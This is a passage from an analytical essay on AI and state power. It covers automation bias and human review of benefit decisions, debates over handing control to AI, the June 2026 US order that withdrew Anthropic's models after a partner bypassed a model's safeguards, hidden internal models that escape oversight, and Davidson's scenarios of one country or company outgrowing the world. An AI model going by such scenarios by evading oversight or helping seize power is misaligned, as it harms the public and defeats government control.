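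Some British officials want to stop well short of full automation. In interviews for *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of AI in the British public sector, one participant said that AI should not make decisions affecting benefit payments or claims. Another described a social worker who asked Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and got a summary that said something completely different. If she hadn't read it and noticed, the person being assessed might have received the wrong care plan. A ban on automated decisions would not have prevented this error, because a human was making the decision and the error was in the summary.

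### Whether human review still works

Most legal safeguards depend on a person somewhere in the process. European data protection law gives people a right to human intervention in some automated decisions, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed 41 such policies and found that they require oversight that, on the evidence, people cannot provide.

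Much of that evidence concerns automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them. It also reports that dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

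Experience seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. When experts did something close to their real work, researchers found much weaker bias or none. This is encouraging for doctors and senior caseworkers, but less so for clerks with daily quotas, who may be as well trained as the experts but are also under pressure to hurry.

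Reviewers may also get worse over time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of automation erodes the critical skills that oversight requires, and that current AI agents give users almost no help in checking them. The paper calls for developers to build in such help and for employers to set up routines that maintain people's skills.

Better training would not solve the problem of a model that is more accurate than its reviewer. Suppose a model decides 98% of claims correctly, a reviewer working alone decides 90% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. Out of 1,000 yes-or-no claims, they will disagree about 116. The model will be right in 98 of those and the reviewer in 18. Overruling the model at every disagreement would cut accuracy to 90%, and never overruling it would leave accuracy at 98%. Review improves the results only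 if the reviewer can tell the 18 from the 98. In practice this would be harder, because the cases that confuse a model often confuse people too. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people making judgments with an AI that is usually but not always right, and finds that it is not easy to give them useful help.

Once the model is clearly better than human reviewers, asking a person to approve every decision becomes an expensive formality. But reviewers can still contribute information the model lacks. If Maria tells a reviewer that her employer paid late, the reviewer may be right to overrule the model, even if it is more accurate in general. A reviewer who hears from the claimant is therefore more useful than one who only rereads the same file.

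People also have to decide what counts as a correct decision, including whether the agency should forgive an honest mistake on a form. They can't settle that with an accuracy score, and a model trained on past decisions will reproduce earlier officials' views on it.

*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that debates about oversight focus too much on the operator and too little on whether the person affected can understand, question and change the decision. In a benefits office, this would mean giving a refused claimant the facts and the rule behind the refusal, and a hearing with someone who can decide the claim again. This takes much less work than reviewing every decision, because most people whose claims succeed will not ask for a hearing. This approach is weakest for people who never learn that a model was used to assess them, such as those on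 a software-generated list for extra police attention.

Audits can find those cases, and here automation makes accountability easier. An auditor can give a model ten thousand invented claims, change only the applicant's race or the date of a wage payment, and see which decisions change, a test nobody could run on a clerk. But the auditor needs access to the exact system the agency uses and enough independence to publish the results. Privacy technology could limit the despotic uses of the same data, for instance by letting an agency check that Maria's income is below the limit without seeing her bank statements.

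### What slow governments might lose

Governments could avoid many of these mistakes by automating slowly, but Hammond thinks they will lose much of their role if they do. In a later essay in the Foundation for American Innovation series, he describes a default future in which the American government hardly changes while everyone else adopts AI. In his scenario for 2032 to 2035, AI accountants make tax returns so complicated that the share audited by the tax agency collapses. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so more disputes go to private arbitrators who use AI judges. Private satellites and sensors make much of the National Weather Service redundant. By the end of the 2030s, neighbourhoods run their own surveillance networks, and the federal government mostly manages contracts.

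Those dates are years away, so the main predictions cannot yet be tested. The clearest early support concerns the regulation of AI itself. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) describes a "morally binding" commitment that the heads of the largest AI companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. President Trump also signed it. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties. The American government has therefore left to private bodies a job that many people would expect it to do itself. It did so by choice, not because AI had overwhelmed its staff.

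Other events fit the forecast less well, because a government that is slow in its benefit offices can still act forcefully where it sees a threat to national security. Parekh (2026) notes in the blog series *AI* that the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January to stop China from using restricted AI chips through cloud services. The Senate had not acted by late November, but the Commerce Department moved against the same practice that month.

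Hammond's historical example is also less one-sided than he suggests. He describes how taxis in New York went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years as people switched to apps such as Uber, and he treats this as a shift from a public commission to private platforms. But the city continued to regulate the industry. It acted late, restricting new licences for app-based cars in 2018 and setting minimum pay for their drivers.

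A government also does not necessarily give up sovereignty when it gives up a function. Private arbitration works largely because courts will enforce the result, and a state that pays a company to forecast the weather can cancel the contract. Outsourcing becomes more serious if the government can no longer do the job itself or judge whether the contractor is doing it well. In Hammond's more extreme scenario for the 2040s, cities reorganise as company towns and provide their own security. If those cities stopped answering to the federal government, the kind of political unit that governs would have changed, but he offers much less evidence for that than for a loss of functions.

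Faster rule-making is the obvious defence. Bullock and colleagues suggest regulation that adjusts to new conditions without constant human intervention, and testing new methods locally first. Speed also has a drawback, because people can follow only the rules they know about. A legislature could set and publish a range within which software may adjust a technical limit, such as permitted emissions on a smoggy day. It should be much more careful about letting software change who qualifies for help with rent. Automated enforcement also makes it more urgent to rewrite old laws that were bearable only because officials ignored small violations.

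### Which decisions people should keep

These choices are part of a much broader dispute. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, published in TIME on 1 December, Will Marshall (2026) described the world as approaching a point where machines could take over key decisions across society. Critics have begun to use the word "handoverism" for the view that humanity will, or should, let AI take control of its future. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) recalls a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who did not want a permanent loss of human control but saw no other likely outcome, and thought it better than everyone dying. Teslo objects that even the hopeful versions of this future leave people little room to determine their own lives, an objection that would hold even if the models made no mistakes.

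The best reply comes from Mowshowitz (2026), who does not want a handover either. He argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that every alternative he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI in the first place. Boaz Barak proposes using trustworthy AI to monitor other AI while people stay in charge. This would require a limit on the pace of progress, and Mowshowitz points out that Barak does not know how to set or enforce one. An organisation that waits for human approval could also lose to a competitor that does not.

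That last pressure varies a great deal across government. It is strong in a war, where a few seconds can matter, and among companies racing to build better models. It is weak in a housing office, because no rival country gains much if a human judge hears Maria's appeal, and the hearing mostly adds expense and delay. Governments can therefore keep people responsible for many of their most coercive decisions, such as locking someone up, taking a child into care or cutting off an income, even if they automate most of the work around those decisions.

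Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *human control principle*, takes a middle position. People already let machines make many decisions, and Greene thinks it matters that they consciously choose which ones. For a government, that choice means little unless it can later hand those decisions back to people. That would require staff who can still decide claims without the model, a skill Mitchell and colleagues expect automation to erode. An agency could protect this skill by having clerks decide a random share of claims unaided, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand.

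## AI companies and the governments that can command them

An agency that can no longer decide claims without a model depends on the model's supplier. Most suppliers are private, and some writers think the largest technology companies are becoming powers in their own right.

Ian Bremmer, a political scientist who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, made the best-known version of this argument in a 2021 article, "The Technopolar Moment". In a technopolar world, large technology companies count among the great powers. In a summary of the article, *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer wrote that the internet could end the Westphalian state system, which he dates to 1648.

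In September 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to switch on its Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea to let drone boats attack the Russian fleet. Elon Musk, who controls the company, refused, so a businessman in effect decided where a country at war could use its weapons. The next year the Pentagon signed its own contract for Starlink service in Ukraine, so that the service no longer depended only on Musk's goodwill.

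In 2021, Bremmer sketched several possible outcomes, including companies displacing governments as the main authorities in a global digital order and governments reasserting control over a divided internet. His 2025 follow-up, "The Technopolar Paradox", has a different emphasis, reflected in the subtitle GZERO Media gives for it, "The Frightening Fusion of Tech Power and State Power". If the two kinds of power are merging, it matters less whether companies replace states than which of them gives the orders when they disagree.

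Srivastava and Bullock (2024), in *AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty*, expect AI to entangle public and private power. They reject the idea that companies will replace governments, and expect the two to cooperate on some matters and fight over others. Governments regulate AI companies because they want authority over AI, but they also work with those companies because they want to use AI to govern. The European Union does both. It restrains large platforms under one set of laws and helps European firms profit from public data under another.

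They also distinguish three kinds of power. Instrumental power is direct influence over a decision, such as a lobbyist's donation or a minister's order. Structural power comes from holding a position others can't easily do without, and discursive power comes from shaping what people want or regard as normal. A company can be strong in one way and weak in another, which Bremmer's picture of rival poles tends to hide. But entanglement is compatible with almost any balance of power between companies and governments, so the theory does not predict who would win a serious dispute.

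### Companies that once governed

Some companies have held far more political power than any AI developer has. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600, giving it a monopoly on English trade with Asia. A 1661 charter let it send warships and soldiers to its settlements, judge the people who lived there, and make war or peace with non-Christian rulers. In the 1680s the company attacked the Mughal Empire, lost, and had to pay an indemnity and beg the emperor's pardon.

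The East India Company did better as the Mughal empire weakened. In 1757 its troops defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey, and in 1765 the Mughal emperor granted it the right to collect the revenue of Bengal and neighbouring provinces. The company used this revenue to pay for more soldiers, who conquered more territory to tax, the same cycle that Tilly described in European kingdoms. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of about 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

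The British government took these powers back in stages. The company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and asked for a loan. Parliament lent it £1.4 million the next year, but also set up a court in Calcutta with royal judges and gave ministers access to the company's correspondence. An act of 1784 put its political and military affairs under a board that the Crown appointed. Later acts ended its monopoly in India and then its trade. After the Indian revolt of 1857, Parliament transferred the company's territory and army to the Crown. Some of its European soldiers mutinied over their new terms, but the company did not resist by force.

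The Hudson's Bay Company shows that a charter can give a company little power without force to back it. In 1670 Charles II made the company the "true and absolute" owner of all the land that drains into Hudson Bay, more than a third of present-day Canada. Indigenous peoples lived there, and neither he nor the company had any control over it. The charter gave the company much the same powers of war and justice as the East India Company had. In practice it ran trading posts that relied on Indigenous trappers and traders for furs. Its officers also negotiated with First Nations, as when James Douglas made fourteen treaties in the 1850s to buy land from them on Vancouver Island.

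The Hudson's Bay Company also had courts, but it struggled to enforce their verdicts. In 1849 a court at Red River, in what is now Manitoba, convicted the Métis trader Guillaume Sayer of breaking the company's monopoly. Several hundred armed Métis had gathered outside, and the court let him go without punishment, which ended the monopoly there. Twenty years later the company agreed to give up its territory for £300,000 and a share of the farmland. It continued as a retailer until 2025.

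| | East India Company, about 1800 | Hudson's Bay Company, about 1850 | Leading AI developer, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal charter | Royal charter and acts of Parliament, plus revenue rights from the Mughal emperor | Royal charter with powers of government | Ordinary registration as a company |
| Territory | Bengal and other large parts of India | A vast area on paper, mostly trading posts in practice | Offices and data centres on land that states govern |
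| Armed force | About 200,000 soldiers | Armed employees and occasional British troops | Security guards, and models that can find and exploit software flaws |
| Dependence on the home state | Naval protection, courts and renewal of the charter | Courts, and the charter itself | Courts, power supply, and permission to export |

In every row of the table, the AI developer is closer to an ordinary business than to either chartered company. Even the East India Company, which had a larger army than most kings, gave way to Parliament. Its directors and shareholders lived in Britain, where their property and liberty depended on British law. The managers of an AI company depend on the law of their own country in the same way, and they have no army.

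The comparison with the East India Company is less reassuring about how quickly a government notices what a company is doing. A letter from London took about six months to reach Calcutta, so the company's men in Bengal could fight a war before anyone at home had heard of the quarrel. An official in Washington can telephone an AI company in seconds but may not understand what it has built, and that can also delay government control.

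### June and July 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested how firmly the American government could control its AI developers. In April, Anthropic had announced that a model called Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their cyber abilities. Developers could then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom officials would help choose. The order says these provisions do not authorise mandatory licensing.

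On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, in any country, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disagreed with the order but complied. Because it could not check its users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone.

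Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the reason in general terms, citing a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item poses an unacceptable risk of reaching foreign military intelligence.

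The two sides disagreed about the facts, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. According to David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, a trusted partner had shown that it could bypass Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Sacks described the result as a working cyberweapon. Anthropic described a narrow trick that revealed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

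Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the partner's staff as Amazon researchers and reports the company's own tests of their method. In those tests, several weaker models found the same flaws. In the one case where Fable had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. If the claim is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this ability from foreign spies, who could have used another model.

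On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. His letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), noted that the company had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on the same day. It had planned an open launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" and described agreeing to it as the quickest way to a wider release.

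The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. By then the company had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. GPT-5.6 received approval for a broad launch around 8 July.

### Licensing without a licence

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, sees these steps as a licensing system. He made the case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government now influences what standards models must meet, which partners get them early and when the public can have them. Companies call their cooperation voluntary, but they have seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner fears that a president could use this power to favour a friendly company,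 or to give one party's campaign early access to a model while denying it to the other's.

In *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal site Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) uses the same phrase, "de facto" licensing. Conner asks which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Nobody outside the process, including allied governments, can be sure, because the White House completed the framework in August and kept it private. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, is suing for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

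The America First Policy Institute, which is close to the administration, reads the June order differently, as standardising something the industry already did. OpenAI, for example, already had a programme that gave trusted defenders early access to models with strong cyber abilities. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a description of the finished framework as a "pre-release cooperation mechanism", under which companies may submit models on agreed security terms.

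The institute's reading fits the text of the order better, but only Conner's explains the events of June. Even so, Anthropic alone received a legal command, and OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached Conner's conclusion from the political right in June, so the complaint is not merely partisan.

The law offers some protection, though less than it might appear. Just Security notes that the government needs statutory authority, existing or new, to impose a permit system, and expects courts to block any attempt without it. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department relied on an existing statute. Rozenshtein considers the authority plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The House of Representatives evidently had doubts too, because it passed a bill in January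 to extend export controls to remote access. The Harvard Law Review calls the rules a strained fit. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision or had to. Anthropic complied, so the legal question was left open.

"Licensing" may be too generous a word for this framework. AI developers outside it can't read the rules, and those inside it have no public standard to point to if officials ask for more. A company applying for a building permit, by contrast, can read the rules and can usually appeal a refusal. Anthropic itself says governments should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

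Routine oversight, meanwhile, is weak. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord that Trump announced on 29 September, which left audits to the companies' own boards. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path to self-regulation. The US government can intervene forcefully in an emergency, even withdrawing a model worldwide in one evening, but it has promised mostly to leave ordinary safety decisions to the companies.

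### Who commanded whom

Anthropic withdrew its best product from hundreds of millions of people within hours of receiving a single letter from the US government, even though it thought the order was mistaken. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* treats this as an example of the control the United States can exert over any AI lab. The episode is also strong evidence against the older version of the technopolar argument, in which companies act as sovereigns.

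But the government needed companies at almost every step. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found the problem, and Anthropic built the fix. Government researchers tested the fix, but Anthropic then promised to lend staff to work alongside official evaluators and to supply computing power for their tests. In Srivastava and Bullock's terms, the government used its instrumental power, while the companies had structural power because officials could not do the technical work without them. A government that depends on companies in this way can stop a model more easily than it can judge whether it should.

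Officials also had reasons to keep the ban short, because the government could not hurt Anthropic without damaging something it wanted for itself. Rozenshtein notes that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry, and that a ban on foreign staff might have excluded some of the researchers best able to fix the flaw.

Rivalry among the developers made the threat more believable. Anthropic has been fighting the Pentagon since February, when negotiations over military use of its models broke down. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. The Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the company challenged this in US courts. A president would find it much harder to punish a company that was years ahead of all the others, because the government would have no substitute.

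A developer could in theory move to a friendlier country. It would have to get its researchers and its model weights, the numbers that make up a model, past its home country's export laws, and find a vast supply of chips and electricity in the new country. It would then be subject to the new country's government. Some writers worry that an AI company could end up governing the world, but no company has yet freed itself from the state where it is based.

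### China's more open control

China's government routinely exercises this kind of authority. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must uphold "core socialist values", and services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, says this gives the government a veto over which AI products citizens can use and what content those products can generate. It fears that American vetting could become similar, since an administration that can block a company's revenue can demand concessions unrelated to security.

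The Chinese government can also discipline the owners of technology companies and influence what the companies buy. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin on what would have been the largest such sale in history. Jack Ma, the company's founder, had publicly criticised the regulators a few days earlier, and he later gave up control of the firm. In 2025 officials pressed Chinese technology companies to avoid certain Nvidia chips, although many of the companies' engineers preferred them.

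Once a developer publishes a model's weights, both the developer and its government have less control over the model. Anthropic could switch Fable off because it ran on computers the company controlled. Several leading Chinese developers, however, publish their model weights, and neither they nor Beijing can recall a copy that someone in Brazil has downloaded. Under the American framework, companies submit only closed models, and Axios reports that nothing in it restricts open models after release.

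### Models that nobody outside has seen

Companies can also avoid scrutiny by not releasing a model. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public, and in June it described the model as better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. But selected partners could use it, and officials knew enough about it to restrict it. If a developer used a model only for its own work, people outside the company might not know it existed.

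Such a model could be a source of power even if no customer ever used it. It could speed up the company's own research, or find flaws in other people's software before anyone else knew of them. The June order does little about this because its 30 days count back from a planned release, so a developer with no plan to release a model would have no obvious reason to bring it to the government. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework would restrict employees' access and require detailed logs during the review, evidently to guard against misuse inside the company. But those limits would apply only to a model the company had already submitted.

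The public knows even less. Aya Ibrahim, a fellow at the AI Now Institute, said that if companies were building or testing harmful capabilities, "we wouldn't know". Officials probably know more, since Anthropic has promised them early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. But that promise covers testing before a broad release, and it depends partly on the company's judgement of which models qualify.

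Secrecy does not make a company independent, because its model still runs in a building that needs power and the people who work on it can warn officials or reporters. A government that learned of a danger could use the same kind of force as it did in June, but it would have to learn in time. Parliament did not pass its first major law to control the East India Company's government until 1773, eight years after the company took over the revenues of Bengal, and it acted then only because the company had run out of money. AI research now moves so fast that a government would need to hear about a powerful internal model within weeks and have its own people who could test it.

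## Whether one country could outgrow all the others

A government with firm control of its AI companies could use them to get ahead of other governments. The state system has already lasted through a century in which the United States was far richer than most other countries. A country richer and stronger than all the others combined would be a bigger change.

No higher authority protects weak states from strong ones, so a weak state's independence depends partly on what other states would do if it were attacked. Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia together defeated Napoleon's France when it came close to dominating Europe. A system of many states can therefore have very unequal members, but it needs a rough balance in which no member can beat every coalition the others might form. Ancient China lost that balance after several large kingdoms had fought one another for more than two centuries.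 One of them, Qin, conquered the remaining six between 230 and 221 BC and ruled alone.

Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead that would let its holder dominate the whole world. Most people who worry about such a lead have weapons in mind. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), an essay he describes as speculative, examines economic growth as another route. The country that leads in AI might grow until everyone else's economy was tiny beside its own, without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule.

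### Growth that speeds up with size

Ordinary economic growth doesn't lead one country to outgrow all the others. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same rate, one that is eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large. Growth rates differ, which is how China caught up with richer countries, but being large has not by itself made a country grow faster.

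AI that could do all intellectual and physical work might change that. A rich country can now build factories quickly, but it can't produce adults to work in them as quickly. With AI and robots, it could spend its output on more labour, which would produce more output to spend on still more labour. This loop alone would make the economy grow at a fast but steady rate. If some of the new workers also did research that made all the others more productive, the growth rate would keep rising, which economists call superexponential growth.

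The simplest equation for an economy whose growth rate rises in proportion to its output is dY/dt = kY², where Y is a country's yearly output, t is time in years and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by Y gives a growth rate of kY, so doubling output doubles the growth rate. Starting from an output of Y0, the solution is Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t).

Suppose that k is 0.001 and that the world consists of two closed blocs with outputs of 60 and 40.

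| Year | Larger bloc: output (growth rate) | Smaller bloc: output (growth rate) | Larger bloc's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 (6%) | 40 (4%) | 60% |
| 10 | 150 (15%) | 67 (7%) | 69% |
| 15 | 600 (60%) | 100 (10%) | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 (600%) | 118 (12%) | 98% |

Little seems to change in the first ten years. The larger bloc takes eight years and four months to double its output, but each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. The smaller bloc follows the same path, always eight years and four months behind. By the end, the larger bloc is growing so fast that this delay leaves the smaller bloc with a fiftieth as much output as the larger one.

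The equation assumes that the blocs exchange neither goods nor ideas, that both are equally good at turning output into growth, and that neither runs short of land, energy or anything else. It also gives the larger bloc infinite output after 16 years and eight months, which is impossible. At best it describes a period of acceleration before some physical limit ends it.

The growth rate this would require is easier to estimate. Davidson estimates that a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3%. If both follow the same growth path until output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, making the leader's economy 128 times as large as its rival's. He thinks economies may eventually be able to double in weeks, though he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

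### Trade and supply chains

The simple version of the argument fails because countries trade. If the two blocs in the example merged their economies, both would grow at the combined rate, which would start at 10%, and each would keep its share of the total. After eight years the larger bloc's part would be worth 300, compared with 115 if it had cut itself off.

Isolation would be worse still for a country that started with less than half of the world's output. The United States produces about a quarter. If it closed its borders while everyone else traded freely, the same equation implies that its share would fall below 5% within twelve years. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can isolate itself without losing share.

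Davidson thinks an early lead in AI could take the United States past that mark, and he cites Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution as a precedent. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold, from 1% to 8%. Multiplying America's 25% share by eight would give an impossible 200%, so in his notes he multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's instead. That ratio is now 1 to 3. An eightfold rise makes it 8 to 3, which would give the United States about 73% of world output, close to the 70% he gives in the text. The same calculation raises China's share from a fifth to two thirds.

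The arithmetic is correct, but the precedent is weaker than it sounds. The two British figures are for 1500 and 1900, so the rise took four centuries, and part of it came before the steam engine. It is also easier to multiply a small economy's share than the largest economy's. And Britain did not outgrow the rest of the world, since by 1900 the United States, which had borrowed much British technology, already had a bigger economy.

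A group of countries could reach half of world output more easily than a single country could. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5%, but they would fall below half without Australia.

The next objection is that no country makes everything it needs. Leading chips, for instance, depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on TSMC's factories in Taiwan. Davidson imagines a sudden break in trade that cuts every country's output to a third. Because all countries would shrink by the same proportion, a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half, and if its economy doubled every year it would soon make up the loss. The leader could also separate from its partners gradually, or threaten to leave in order to get a trade deal that let it keep pulling ahead.

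His reply depends heavily on timing. In the worked example, if the larger bloc lost two thirds of its output in the first year, it would need 33 years to get back to where it started, but only four months if it waited until year 16.5. A sensible leader would therefore keep trading until late in the process, which would give its partners years to notice what was happening and copy what they bought. It is also doubtful that everyone would lose equally from a break in trade. A country that designs excellent AI but imports its chips could lose far more than the countries that make them.

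### How fast others could copy

Davidson himself finds copying, or technological diffusion, the most convincing objection. The country at the frontier has to do difficult research, while those behind it can buy, imitate or steal the results. This is partly why Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades.

AI has spread in the same way. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model included a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power spent on each answer, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made such models much easier to reproduce. Developers can also train a model on the answers of a rival's model if the rival sells access to it. Robots and chips are even harder to keep secret, because a buyer can take them apart.

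More recent evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. A country that cannot afford this year's best model can therefore expect to run an equally good one quite soon. It may not need to buy that model from the leading country either, since open-weight models are only about half a year behind the best closed ones, at least in cybersecurity.

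These figures are less reassuring about a race. Falling costs make old capabilities cheap for everyone, but by then the leader has moved on to new ones. Comparisons of released models also leave out the models that companies keep for their own use. If a company stopped releasing its best models, the true gap could widen while the gap between released models stayed the same.

A six-month gap also matters more when economies grow faster. Suppose a follower's whole economy runs six months behind the leader's. If output doubles every year, the leader's economy is only 1.4 times as large and produces 59% of their combined output. If output doubles every month, the leader's economy is 64 times as large and produces more than 98%. Diffusion would have to speed up along with growth to preserve the balance. It might, if followers had capable AI of their own to study the leader's products. Human engineers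 would probably take too long to dismantle a robot and redesign a factory.

However, a lead in AI models does not necessarily become an economic lead, and Davidson has a good reason to expect new industries to spread. If the United States led in AI, it would have a vast supply of cheap mental labor, but most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be elsewhere. American companies would earn the most by selling their AI's help abroad. In his example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to build advanced robots with machines already in German factories. The robots are then in Germany, where they build the next generation and the German government can tax their output.

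It is harder to say which country would get the profits. If several American companies competed to sell this help, the German firms might keep most of the gains, but a single supplier could charge monopoly prices. It might then use the money to buy the factories, or it might instruct its AI not to help foreign firms copy American products. The railways and mines that European companies once built across Africa and Asia did little for the people who lived there, but most of those people were under colonial rule, while Germany has a government that can set terms.

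To stop diffusion, the American government would have to forbid sales that both its own companies and their customers wanted. The ban would make the country poorer in the short run in exchange for a larger share of a smaller world economy. Davidson doubts that the United States is coordinated enough to do this, and thinks that excluding friendly democracies would offend many Americans. He thinks it could still happen if a small group seized power in a coup and ran the government with obedient AI. A more likely route, in his view, is that the United States and its allies extend their current controls on chip exports and try to outgrow authoritarian countries together.

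Each member of such an alliance, as in the Hanseatic League, would gain by quietly selling to the other side while its partners kept the ban. The members with the most to sell, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, would give up the most by complying. A shared fear of China might hold the alliance together for some years, but its members would also have to trust that the United States would not later leave them behind too.

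### The fear of being next

In his last objection, Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of the world economy. Any 51 of them could form a closed bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

Davidson gives four reasons they might join anyway. Some would accept the risk, as people who stage coups do. A common ideology might unite the bloc, and no smaller group inside it would have an equally strong reason to break away. Members might use AI to make promises they could not later break. And if the bloc were a single country, its government could stop half of the economy from leaving. He finds the arguments about a common ideology and a single government most persuasive.

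The argument from government is strong, and it favours one large country over an alliance. Ideology looks less dependable, because one ally can lose a great deal even if the two never become enemies. Britain and the United States shared a language, liberal institutions and an enemy during the Second World War, but the American government still used its position as Britain's creditor to press for an end to the British Empire's trade preferences.

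### Sunlight and permanent leads

Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the earth, so a country that could build solar collectors and factories across the solar system would have access to vastly more energy than all the economies on earth combined. Davidson bases two separate arguments on this.

In the bolder scenario, a country with perhaps 60% of world output takes more than 90% of the resources in space, because whoever arrives first can take nearly everything. He leaves open whether space would work this way. Other countries could see the danger and insist on a share, or launch their own machines a little later. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also forbids governments to claim the moon or other celestial bodies, but it could not physically stop a country that ignored it.

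The more modest argument does not require one side to win a race outright. Growth on Earth must eventually slow as technology approaches its limits, and countries that had fallen behind could then catch up. But suppose the leader had 90% of world output when space industry became possible, and took 90% of the new resources. Its lead would then rest on owning those resources, which others can't copy as they can technology, and it could last indefinitely. If this is right, for other countries to catch up, technology has to spread to them before the leader expands into space.

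### One company instead of one country

Davidson also asks whether a single AI company could outgrow the world. One advantage it would have over a country is that its managers could refuse any sale that helped a competitor, whereas a government has to control thousands of firms that want to sell. A company that was the first to automate AI research might hold a monopoly on the best AI for months, and could use it to buy up chips and lobby against regulation.

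The company would then need a vast amount of machinery. Davidson puts the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. If a company started with $1 trillion of robots and factories and had nine months before a rival caught up, its stock would have to double every month to exceed that total, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson first thought this unlikely because he expected a doubling to take about a year just after AGI arrived. In a later note he called it more plausible, since the company might by then have AI far better than AGI. The company would also need the government not to intervene while it built enough industry to challenge an army. The American government's treatment of Anthropic in June suggests that a company would not get that far without official support.

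### Forecasts of slower growth

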